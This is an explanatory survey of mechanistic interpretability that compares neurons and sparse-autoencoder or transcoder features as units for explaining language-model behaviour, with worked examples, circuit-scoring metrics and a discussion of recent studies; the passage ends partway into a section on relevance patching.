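# Sparse features and neurons as explanations of what language models do

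## Neurons, weights and sparse features

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Researchers in the field currently study mainly large language models, which are programs that predict how a text continues. Engineers choose a model's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, and nobody knows in advance what any of them will do. To explain an output, researchers must first choose units, the parts of the computation that the explanation will mention.

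A language model's neurons are the hidden units of certain layers, and its weights are the numbers that training sets. Both are already part of the model, but since 2023 many researchers have preferred to use sparse features, which they have to construct. They train a second network on the model's internal activity, and this network splits the activity into features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Some features have an obvious meaning. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found one that is active only on apostrophes and another that is active only on the word "the".

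Single neurons are rarely easy to interpret, which is why features became the usual units of explanation. Two recent papers have made the choice between neurons and features less clear. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced a grammatical behaviour to sets of neurons about as small as the sets of features that account for it. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many learned features closely match individual neurons. It is therefore an open question whether features add anything to an explanation in neurons and weights, and these units need to be defined carefully before asking it.

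### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds something:

r(ℓ) = r(ℓ−1) + attn(ℓ) + mlp(ℓ)

Here r(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ. The attention part, attn(ℓ), brings in information from other tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) part works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Because layers only add to the stream, the stream at any point equals the original token vector plus the contributions of all earlier layers. In their survey *Understanding AI from the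 Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) identify this property as the one that lets researchers split a model's computation into separate contributions.

The neurons sit inside the MLP layer. In older designs each neuron takes one weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Recent model families such as Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, which take two weighted sums of the input x and multiply them:

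g_i = W_gate,i · x and u_i = W_up,i · x

a_i = σ(g_i) · u_i

σ(g_i) is close to zero when g_i is very negative and close to g_i when g_i is very positive, so g_i works as a gate on u_i. The result, a_i, is the neuron's activation. The layer then multiplies each activation by that neuron's output vector, W_down,i, and adds up the products to get mlp(ℓ). The W's are weights, which stay the same for every text, whereas activations change from token to token.

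*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the example of a neuron whose gate vector detects that a verb is expected next, and whose W_up and W_down vectors both correspond to the word "review". When the stream points towards a verb and towards "review", the neuron adds more "review". When it points towards a verb and away from "review", u_i is negative, so the activation is too, and the neuron pushes the stream further away from that word. A gated neuron can therefore have two different effects depending on the sign of its activation, and researchers often count each sign, or pole, as a separate unit.

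Each pole also has roughly one input direction. For large positive g_i, the activation is close to the plain product g_i·u_i, which equals ¼[(u_i + g_i)² − (u_i − g_i)²]. A strongly positive activation goes with a large u_i + g_i, and a strongly negative one with a large gap between g_i and u_i, so Shabalin and Piotrowski give the positive pole the input direction W_up,i + W_gate,i and the negative pole W_up,i − W_gate,i. The approximation is good only at high activations. There, a neuron pole has one input direction and one output direction, like a learned feature, so the two can be compared directly.

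It matters that "neuron" means the activation a_i, measured before the output weights, because the individual coordinates of the MLP output have no special standing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why with a thought experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If only linear maps act on a vector, we can apply an invertible transformation to it, such as a rotation, and undo the transformation in the weights that come next. Every coordinate then holds a different number, but the model's outputs stay the same. This applies to the residual stream and to the MLP output, which goes straight into the stream.

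The trick fails inside the MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the original axes are special, and researchers say the activations have a privileged basis. In practice, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundredth as many units to account for a behaviour when they used MLP activations as when they used the coordinates of MLP outputs.

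### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron can be a natural axis without having one clear meaning. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In one small language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are common. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to use the language model GPT-4 to write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons.

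Superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons are observed to be polysemantic. In its standard form, which comes from Elhage and colleagues, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Because of the overlap, the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of others. This confusion is rare if each concept is rare, and a nonlinear function can remove much of what remains. Elhage and colleagues, like many papers, call the represented concepts "features", although a unit that a dictionary has learned need not correspond to anything the network represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that every concept's direction overlap with that of at least one other concept in the set, and that a single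 decoder be able to recover the strength of every concept to a stated accuracy.

If a layer has directions for more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several concepts, so superposition leads to polysemanticity. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two concepts that lie along the axes of two neurons and rotate them by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both concepts, but the two directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back separates the concepts without loss. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives a less artificial example. A small network can approximate the product x·y by computing the squares of x + y and x − y and subtracting one from the other. Its neurons look polysemantic because they are active when x is large and also when y is large. But the network doesn't need superposition,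 since it has four neurons and the problem has only two dimensions.

A change of coordinates will undo polysemanticity that comes from a rotation, without adding units, but it is not enough under superposition, because there are more concepts than coordinates. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as unproven in large language models, as opposed to toy networks.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

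Researchers who take superposition seriously look for the overlapping directions by training another network to find them. The most common choice is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which tries to rebuild an activation vector x out of a few items from a long list. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues it computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = Σ c_i f_i

Each f_i, a row of the matrix M, is the direction of one feature, and c_i is that feature's activation. The whole set of features is the dictionary, usually several times larger than the number of entries in x. The training procedure adjusts M and b to make this loss small:

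L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second penalizes active features by adding up their activations, weighted by α. Cunningham and colleagues also fix every f_i at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the c_i and stretching the f_i to compensate. Later designs often use separate matrices for encoding and decoding, and some drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

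The training loss has no term for meaning, so a person or a language model attaches a concept to each feature afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description from text samples on which a feature was active, then use that description to predict the feature's activation on other samples. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In one dictionary, a feature described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. Another, described as representing actions that a subject or object performs, scored −0.11, so its description did not help predict when it was active.

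An SAE describes a state of the model. A transcoder imitates a step of its computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave it almost the same equations, where x is now the input to an MLP layer:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Unlike an SAE, which is trained to reconstruct its input x, a transcoder is trained to predict the MLP layer's output, MLP(x). Dunefsky and colleagues wanted this because an SAE feature's direction is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing one SAE feature's effect on another through an MLP layer means tracing it through all of those neurons. With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, a feature's direct effect on a later feature at the same token equals its activation times the dot product of its output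 direction (a column of W_dec) with the later feature's input direction (a row of W_enc). The dot product is the same for every text, so it acts as a fixed weight between the two features, but it is computed from the transcoders' weights, which stand in for the model's.

A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea by letting each feature contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers as well as its own. Researchers can replace all of a model's MLP layers with these approximations. The resulting replacement model is easier to trace than the original, but it lacks whatever the dictionary failed to capture.

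### Six concepts on four neurons

A small example shows what an SAE's encoder can and cannot do. Suppose a layer has four neurons and the text contains six possible concepts. Four neurons form six pairs, so each concept can have its own pair: (1,2), (1,3), (1,4), (2,3), (2,4) or (3,4). When a concept is present, it adds 1 to the activation of both its neurons. Each neuron responds to three concepts, so it is polysemantic. The six concept directions share four dimensions, and any two concepts that share a neuron have directions 60 degrees apart.

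For the concept on neurons i and j, use the encoder

c_ij = ReLU(a_i + a_j − 1)

Suppose only the concept on (1,2) is present, so the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0). The encoder for (1,2) gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The encoder for (1,3) gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, as do those for the other three pairs that include exactly one of neurons 1 and 2. For (3,4) the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Only the correct feature is active, because the −1 cancels the 1 that a single shared neuron contributes. The same holds for each of the six concepts.

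If the concepts on (1,2) and (3,4) occur together, the activations are (1, 1, 1, 1). Every pair adds up to 2, so all six encoders give 1, and six features are active when only two concepts are present. If the decoder adds each feature's direction back, it rebuilds the activations as (3, 3, 3, 3), because each neuron belongs to three pairs. No encoder could tell from these activations which two concepts are present, because the concepts on (1,3) and (2,4) together also produce (1, 1, 1, 1), as do those on (1,4) and (2,3).

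This encoder also fails on other combinations, which a better procedure could work out from the same four numbers. The concepts on (1,2) and (1,3) together give (2, 1, 1, 0), and no other combination of the six gives that. The encoder returns 2 for each of the true concepts and 1 for the absent ones on (1,4) and (2,3).

How much this matters depends on how rare the concepts are. If each of the six concepts appears on one token in a hundred, independently of the others, exactly one appears on about 5.7 per cent of tokens, and two or more on about 0.15 per cent. The encoder is therefore nearly always right, but it would be a poor tool for studying how the concepts interact.

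### Interventions and the scoring of circuits

Testing claims about causes requires experiments that change something inside the model and observe the output. One such experiment is ablation, which removes a unit by setting its activation either to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a body of text (mean ablation). Zero ablation is simpler, but if a neuron's activation is usually far from zero, the rest of the model receives activations that never arise in normal use. Mean ablation is milder, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) relays earlier objections that it can still put the model in an unnatural state, can affect performance unpredictably, and erases variation the model may depend on.

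Steering raises or lowers a unit's activation to push the output in some direction. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, gives a unit the value that it takes on a different input. On a neuron, all of these just mean overwriting a_i. To change a feature's activation from c_j to some new value c_j′, a researcher moves the activation vector along the feature's direction:

x′ = x + (c_j′ − c_j) f_j

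This method adds only the difference to x, so the part of x that the dictionary failed to reconstruct doesn't change. Cunningham and colleagues used it on sentences in which Alice gives something to Bob. They ran the model on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place and saved the feature activations. They then substituted some of those activations into the run on the original sentence and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa version.

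Ablation also supplies the usual way to judge a circuit, a small part of the computation that supposedly produces a given behaviour. Arora and colleagues follow the procedure of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which built circuits out of SAE features. Their test behaviour is agreement between subject and verb. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and the measure m is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit, C̄ for everything outside it, and ∅ for the case in which every unit is ablated. Then m(C, x) is the measure on input x when the units in C work normally and all others sit at their mean values. Averaging over inputs (E),

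Faithfulness(C) = E[m(C, x) − m(∅, x)] / E[m(M, x) − m(∅, x)]

Completeness(C) = E[m(C̄, x) − m(∅, x)] / E[m(M, x) − m(∅, x)]

In an invented example, the full model's average logit difference is 5 and the fully ablated model's is 1. If the circuit alone yields 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit yields 1.8, completeness is (1.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.2. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. Both scores are needed because a circuit may be enough to produce the right verb while another part of the model can produce it too. Faithfulness is then high, but so is completeness, because the model can still produce the verb without the circuit.

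*Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows the procedure on a model whose neurons are sparse by design. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives the word "eat" a probability of 0.98. The researchers ranked neurons by their effect on that probability and added them to the circuit until both scores were satisfactory. For 14 of 15 further prompts, the circuit reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95 within 50 neurons, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Such figures depend on the intervention used. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, interchange interventions gave good scores much more easily than mean ablation did, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection.

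### The question in dispute

All sides accept that a feature's activation is computed from the model's activations, because the encoder equation gives c as a function of x. In the four-neuron layer, the four activations determine all six features. When a dictionary describes MLP activations, every intervention on a feature is also a joint intervention on neurons. In the state (2, 1, 1, 0), for example, the concepts on (1,2) and (1,3) are both present. Subtracting the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) once leaves (1, 0, 1, 0), which is the concept on (1,3) alone, whereas setting neurons 1 and 2 to zero leaves (0, 0, 1, 0) and damages both concepts. But subtracting the direction is the same operation as lowering neurons 1 and 2 by one each.

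The disagreement is over whether explaining a model by its features identifies causes that explaining it by its neurons and weights does not. Suppose a neuron in the next layer applies a ReLU to a₁ + a₂ − 1. As long as no more than one concept is present at a time, it is active only when neurons 1 and 2 are active together. Someone who favours features can therefore argue that the combination makes the difference to the output, and that the feature picks out exactly this cause. A sceptic can reply that the two activations, two weights and a bias already fully explain the output, and that the feature is a convenient name for what they do. Which of them is right depends partly on what it means for one description to reduce to another, which philosophers have long debated.

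Whether a feature helps explain a model also depends on what the model does with it. Suppose the next layer takes its input from neuron 1 alone. An SAE could still learn a feature for the pair (1,2), since its loss has no term for what later layers do, but nothing in the model would depend on that pair as such. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues about the logical AND of two inputs, which is 1 only when both are 1. In suitable layers with random weights and no training, a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs, with an error that shrinks as the layer widens. Being able to read a combination out of the activations is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses it.

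For this reason Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength. The weakest claim is that some decoder can recover a concept from the activations better than chance. Stronger claims are that a method has found the concept's actual direction, and that the rebuilt activations can replace the originals without changing the model's behaviour. The strongest claims are that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway the explanation names, and that the explanation predicts the results of interventions it wasn't fitted to. Disputes about features are mostly about these last two claims. Even when both hold for a feature, it is still unsettled whether an account in neurons and weights would have predicted the same results.

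## The view that features are the model's real units

The case for features as real units begins with what training rewards. If superposition lowers a network's error when concepts are rare, training should find it. Elhage and colleagues tested this argument on networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network takes a list x of made-up concepts, squeezes it into a shorter list h and tries to rebuild it:

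h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each concept is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five concepts, two dimensions and every concept always present, the trained network stores only the two most important concepts, at right angles to each other. When the concepts are rarer, it stores more of them, at first in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions. A version without the ReLU stores only as many concepts as it has dimensions, however rare the concepts are.

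A network with one dimension for two equally important concepts shows why. It can represent only the first concept and always output the average value for the second. Or it can represent both by giving the first the direction +1 and the second −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first concept is present, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. (Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.8.) If the second is also present, at 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong. When each concept appears independently with probability p, the expected squared error is p²/3 for sharing the dimension and p/3 − p²/4 for representing only one concept. Sharing is four times worse for concepts that are always present and about a hundred times better for concepts that appear one time in a hundred. The two options have equal error at p = 4/7.

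Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can also compute with concepts stored in superposition, by training some to take absolute values. They hypothesized that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser networks in which each concept has its own neuron. Their working definition of a feature fits this hypothesis: a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. On this account, a language model's features are the neurons of the larger network it approximates, and its actual neurons are compressed mixtures of those features. Elhage and colleagues call the sparse structure the "ground truth" in their toy networks. But they had put the concepts into the data themselves, so they knew what to look for, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

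Removing superposition does not guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, removed it by forcing networks to keep few neurons active, in the extreme case one at a time, but the neurons still had several meanings. They explain this with a small calculation. In their example, one neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Language models are trained to minimize this kind of loss, so training pushes the neuron toward having two meanings.

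Bricken and colleagues concluded that they would have to extract features after training. Their calculation also shows that a dictionary can recover only the distinctions present in the activations. The neuron gives the same output for A and for B, so no dictionary trained on that output could tell them apart.

### The one-layer model of 2023

Bricken and colleagues worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and produced most of the research behind this view. They studied a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer of 512 neurons, which they considered the simplest language model that nobody understood. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, collected 8 billion samples of its neuron activations, and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on these samples. They mostly analyzed an SAE with 4,096 features, or eight per neuron.

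"Towards Monosemanticity" deliberately used a weak dictionary-learning method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), because a stronger algorithm might find combinations that are present in the activations but that the model itself could never read out. An SAE's encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so the model could plausibly extract whatever the encoder extracts. The paper also left the model's output out of the SAE's training loss. A feature's effect on the next token could therefore serve as a separate check on a meaning guessed from the texts that activate it.

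A human rater scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. Scores went up to 14, based partly on the rater's confidence in an interpretation and how well it fitted the examples. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it.

That large gap did much to make sparse features the standard unit, but it measures how easily a person can name a unit. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are composed of features in some fundamental sense or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They took an agnostic position, though they found it suggestive that similar features turned up in different models.

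### Circuit tracing, step by step

A one-layer model has no long chains of internal causes. To find such chains in larger models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a method around cross-layer transcoders. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream that enters the MLP at layer ℓ, the transcoder computes that layer's feature activations a(ℓ) and an estimate ŷ(ℓ) of the MLP's output:

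a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Because the sum in the second line runs over all layers up to ℓ, one feature can replace near-copies in each layer, which shortens the resulting circuits. Training is much like that of an ordinary transcoder, with the error summed over layers. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

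The next step is to swap the MLP layers for the transcoder and run the resulting replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so the easiest predictions did not inflate the figure. Small errors at one layer feed into the next and compound.

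A replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each other token) and the factors by which it rescales the stream between layers, and hold both fixed. Then, at every layer and token, they add an error node, which is the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate. This makes the local model reproduce the original's output exactly, but it would do so even with a bad dictionary, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. An error node has no incoming edges, so the researchers can see what it contributes to later features but not what produced it.

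With attention and rescaling fixed, features affect one another linearly, up to the threshold. The attribution graph records these effects. An edge from feature s to a later feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every linear path from the output directions of s to the input direction of t, through the stream or through the frozen attention. The edges into t add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that t has a threshold of 1.5 and receives 3.0 from one feature, 1.2 from another and −0.4 from an error node. Its input is 3.8, so it is active. Without the first feature the input would be 0.8, and t would be off.

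A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. An algorithm prunes the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Researchers read through the hundreds of nodes that remain, label them from the texts that activate them, and group those that play a similar role into supernodes. This depends on judgement, so two people could group the same graph differently.

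The steps so far describe the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene on the original. Researchers change a group of features, often by reversing the sign of each one's value, add the corresponding change to the original model's MLP outputs over a range of layers, and measure the effect on other features and on the output. They don't recompute the MLP outputs within that range, so features there respond as the graph predicts by construction. For this reason, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) treats the effect on the model's final output as the most important evidence. Even if the output changes as predicted, the transcoder may not copy the model's own mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines this question in a simple case where the mechanism is known.

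### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorized a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, without writing down the middle step.

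In the attribution graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which is the middle step. Features for the word "capital" promote a group labelled "say a capital", which pushes the output towards names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together promote a "say Austin" group, which raises the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a parallel shortcut, so the two-step reasoning is only part of the explanation.

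The researchers then inhibited one group at a time in the original model by clamping its features to a negative multiple of their values. Inhibiting the Dallas features lowered the Texas features and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model completed the sentence with other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely changed the Texas features. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Each result is what one would expect if the groups did what their labels describe.

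In the most persuasive test, the researchers swapped one state for another. A second prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Oakland, and its graph had the same shape, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". The researchers then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, but when the place was not a US state, the researchers had to inject its features more strongly. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit the prompt had set up.

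This result gives considerable support to someone who takes features to be real units. Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, yet the researchers found units for it, labelled and grouped them before measuring the effects of any intervention, and changed the answer in the predicted way. This supports the claim that the model represents Texas in an intermediate step. It doesn't show that the step can be found only in features, and Arora and colleagues have since traced the same task in neurons.

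The method also found features for words that the model had not yet written. Asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break before that second line. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" changed the likely final word, but the same change at any other token had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

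"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples come from the successes. The graphs also don't explain why attention moves information from one token to another, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. The examples therefore show that mechanisms of this sort exist in the model, but they give little evidence of how much of its behaviour features can explain.

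### Features against neurons on factual knowledge

Unlike the work above, *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, ACL 2025) compares features directly with neurons on the same task, factual recall. Chen, Cao and colleagues tested the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 on facts from the ParaRel dataset. They took features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for those models, at three places in each layer: the residual stream after attention, the MLP activations, and the residual stream after the MLP. Their neurons were "knowledge neurons", which earlier research had proposed as the places where a model stores facts. They located these neurons with their own 2024 method.

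The main measure was the proportional drop in the probability of the correct answer after ablation. For example, if ablation lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the drop is 0.8. Ablating the selected features from the stream after the MLP produced a drop of about 0.85, about 1.9 times the drop from ablating the selected neurons. Ablating only the most active feature there produced a drop of about 0.6, roughly three times the drop from ablating a single neuron.

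Features were also easier to describe than neurons. The features after the MLP averaged about 0.6 on an interpretability score like that of Cunningham and colleagues, four times the average for neurons. In a further test, the models received 2,591 facts at a time, with a varying share from five chosen relations. The features tied to those relations became steadily more active as the share rose, while the corresponding neurons were active even when none of the facts came from those relations.

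The ablation figures overstate the advantage of features, for two reasons. First, Chen and colleagues ablated a neuron by setting its activation to zero, but to ablate a feature they encoded the activations, set the feature to zero, decoded, and replaced the original activations with the result. That also deletes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so some of the lost probability may have nothing to do with the feature. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by changing the activations only along the feature's direction. Second, the residual stream after the MLP contains the output of attention and every earlier layer, whereas a neuron contributes to the output of one MLP layer. Features taken from the MLP activations are a closer match to neurons. They scored only about 10 per cent below the best features and still comfortably above the neurons, although they share the reconstruction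 problem. The neuron results also depend on one way of choosing neurons, so a better choice might narrow the gap.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether features help to remove knowledge. They taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a made-up social security number, and then tried to erase them by changing weights. The neuron method set all the output weights of each chosen neuron to zero. Their method, FeatureEdit, decoded each chosen feature to see where its contribution was largest and set only the matching output weights to zero. After FeatureEdit the models failed to give the private fact about 80 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for the neuron method. On rephrased questions, the figures were 70 and 25 per cent. The models still answered about 70 per cent of unrelated questions correctly after FeatureEdit, against 20 per cent after the neuron method. FeatureEdit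 clearly worked better here. But both methods ultimately change the MLP's weights, and FeatureEdit deletes fewer per neuron, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of choosing by features from the benefit of deleting fewer weights.

### What the view says about neurons

Researchers who hold this view accept that the neurons do the computing and that a single neuron sometimes corresponds to a single concept. Elhage and colleagues expect the nonlinearity to encourage some concepts to line up with single neurons, and in their toy networks some do. But researchers who hold this view claim that this happens too rarely in language models for neurons to be the general units of explanation, and that the units with consistent meanings and effects are usually directions spread over many neurons.

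Circuit tracing doesn't strictly require features either. Ameisen and colleagues note that one could run the remaining steps with MLP neurons in place of the transcoder and still learn something useful. They defend the transcoder because it makes circuits smaller and easier to interpret, which they think justifies the effort of training it. For arithmetic, their features led to an account that broadly agrees with the one Nikankin and colleagues had reached from neurons. On the prompt "36+59=", the features formed one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But suppressing those for a number ending in 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92.

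People who hold this view also differ in how much they claim. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that features are the basic units of computation in models, much as cells are the building blocks of organisms, but add that their notion of a feature remains fuzzy. Chen and colleagues prefer features as units of analysis but concede that they aren't natural units, since someone has to train an SAE to get them. The stronger claim depends more on superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition.

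If a model consists of features, researchers should in principle be able to decompose it completely and describe how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that this had historically been the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, but that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult and more urgent work had come up. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers catch less by reading their output, and the company increasingly has to investigate why its models misbehaved. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in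 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

These decisions are about priorities, and neither is evidence that features are unreal. But they do mean that two of the best-equipped teams have moved on without the complete decomposition that would have best supported the strong claim. Anthropic has had more success translating activations into ordinary text, and it now builds some of its monitoring on tools that do this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version in which one copy of the model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together to make the rebuilt vector match the original as closely as possible. The method doesn't use a dictionary, so it has no fixed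 list of units.

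## The view that neurons are enough

Training a transcoder for circuit tracing is worthwhile only if the model's own neurons would give a worse explanation. Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, noticed that nobody had properly checked this. Ameisen and colleagues had compared their transcoder with neurons, counting a neuron only when its activation exceeded a threshold, but they had not run their full tracing method on ordinary neurons. Work on SAE circuits had used MLP output coordinates as its baseline, and those are a poor substitute for neurons.

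Arora and colleagues conclude that researchers should learn as much as they can from neurons before training a dictionary. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and claims that most neurons in current models already have one understandable function, so there is little to untangle. The first claim could be true without the second, because the set of neurons behind a behavior can be small even if the individual neurons are hard to understand.

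### Verb agreement, neuron by neuron

Arora and colleagues' main test uses the subject-verb benchmark from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Each item is a pair of unfinished sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, such as "The parent" and "The parents". Two of the four templates place a second noun between the subject and the verb. "The secretaries near the cars" needs "have", and "The athlete that the managers like" needs "does", even though the nearest noun, "managers", is plural. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 MLP layers of 14,336 neurons each. Each neuron counts as a separate unit at each token, so a five-word sentence has more than two million units.

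The researchers scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences and put the k highest-scoring ones into the circuit. They set everything else to its mean value and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They repeated this for many values of k with neurons, with the coordinates of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream, and with the features of SAEs trained on each of those three. The SAEs had eight features per coordinate, or 32,768 per layer. An SAE's reconstruction error could also join the circuit as a unit if it scored highly enough, which if anything favoured the features.

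Ablating two million units one at a time for every sentence is impractical, so the scores have to come from gradients. The gradient of the logit difference m with respect to an activation v measures how fast m changes when v changes slightly, so it can miss the effect of a larger change. Suppose m increases by the same amount as v until v reaches 1 and then stays constant, and that v is 3 on one sentence and 0 on its partner. The gradient at 3 is zero, although the neuron has raised m by 1. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, moves v from 0 to 3 in small steps, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in v. Here the average is ⅓, and ⅓ × 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

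With ten steps, this method produced the hundredfold gap in circuit size between neurons and MLP-output coordinates. The size of the gap makes sense because each neuron writes a vector with 4,096 entries to the stream. A single neuron's effect therefore spreads over thousands of coordinates, and a circuit has to include a great many of them to carry it. Arora and colleagues also found that neurons' scores vary more and have more extreme values than those of the other units, so the top few neurons account for more of the total.

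SAE features still needed somewhat fewer units than neurons did. The rest of the gap turned out to depend on the scoring method.

### How relevance patching assigns credit

Integrated gradients is noisy in deep models, and ten steps give only a rough average. Arora and colleagues replaced it with relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time. Arora's group was the first to apply RelP to single MLP neurons.

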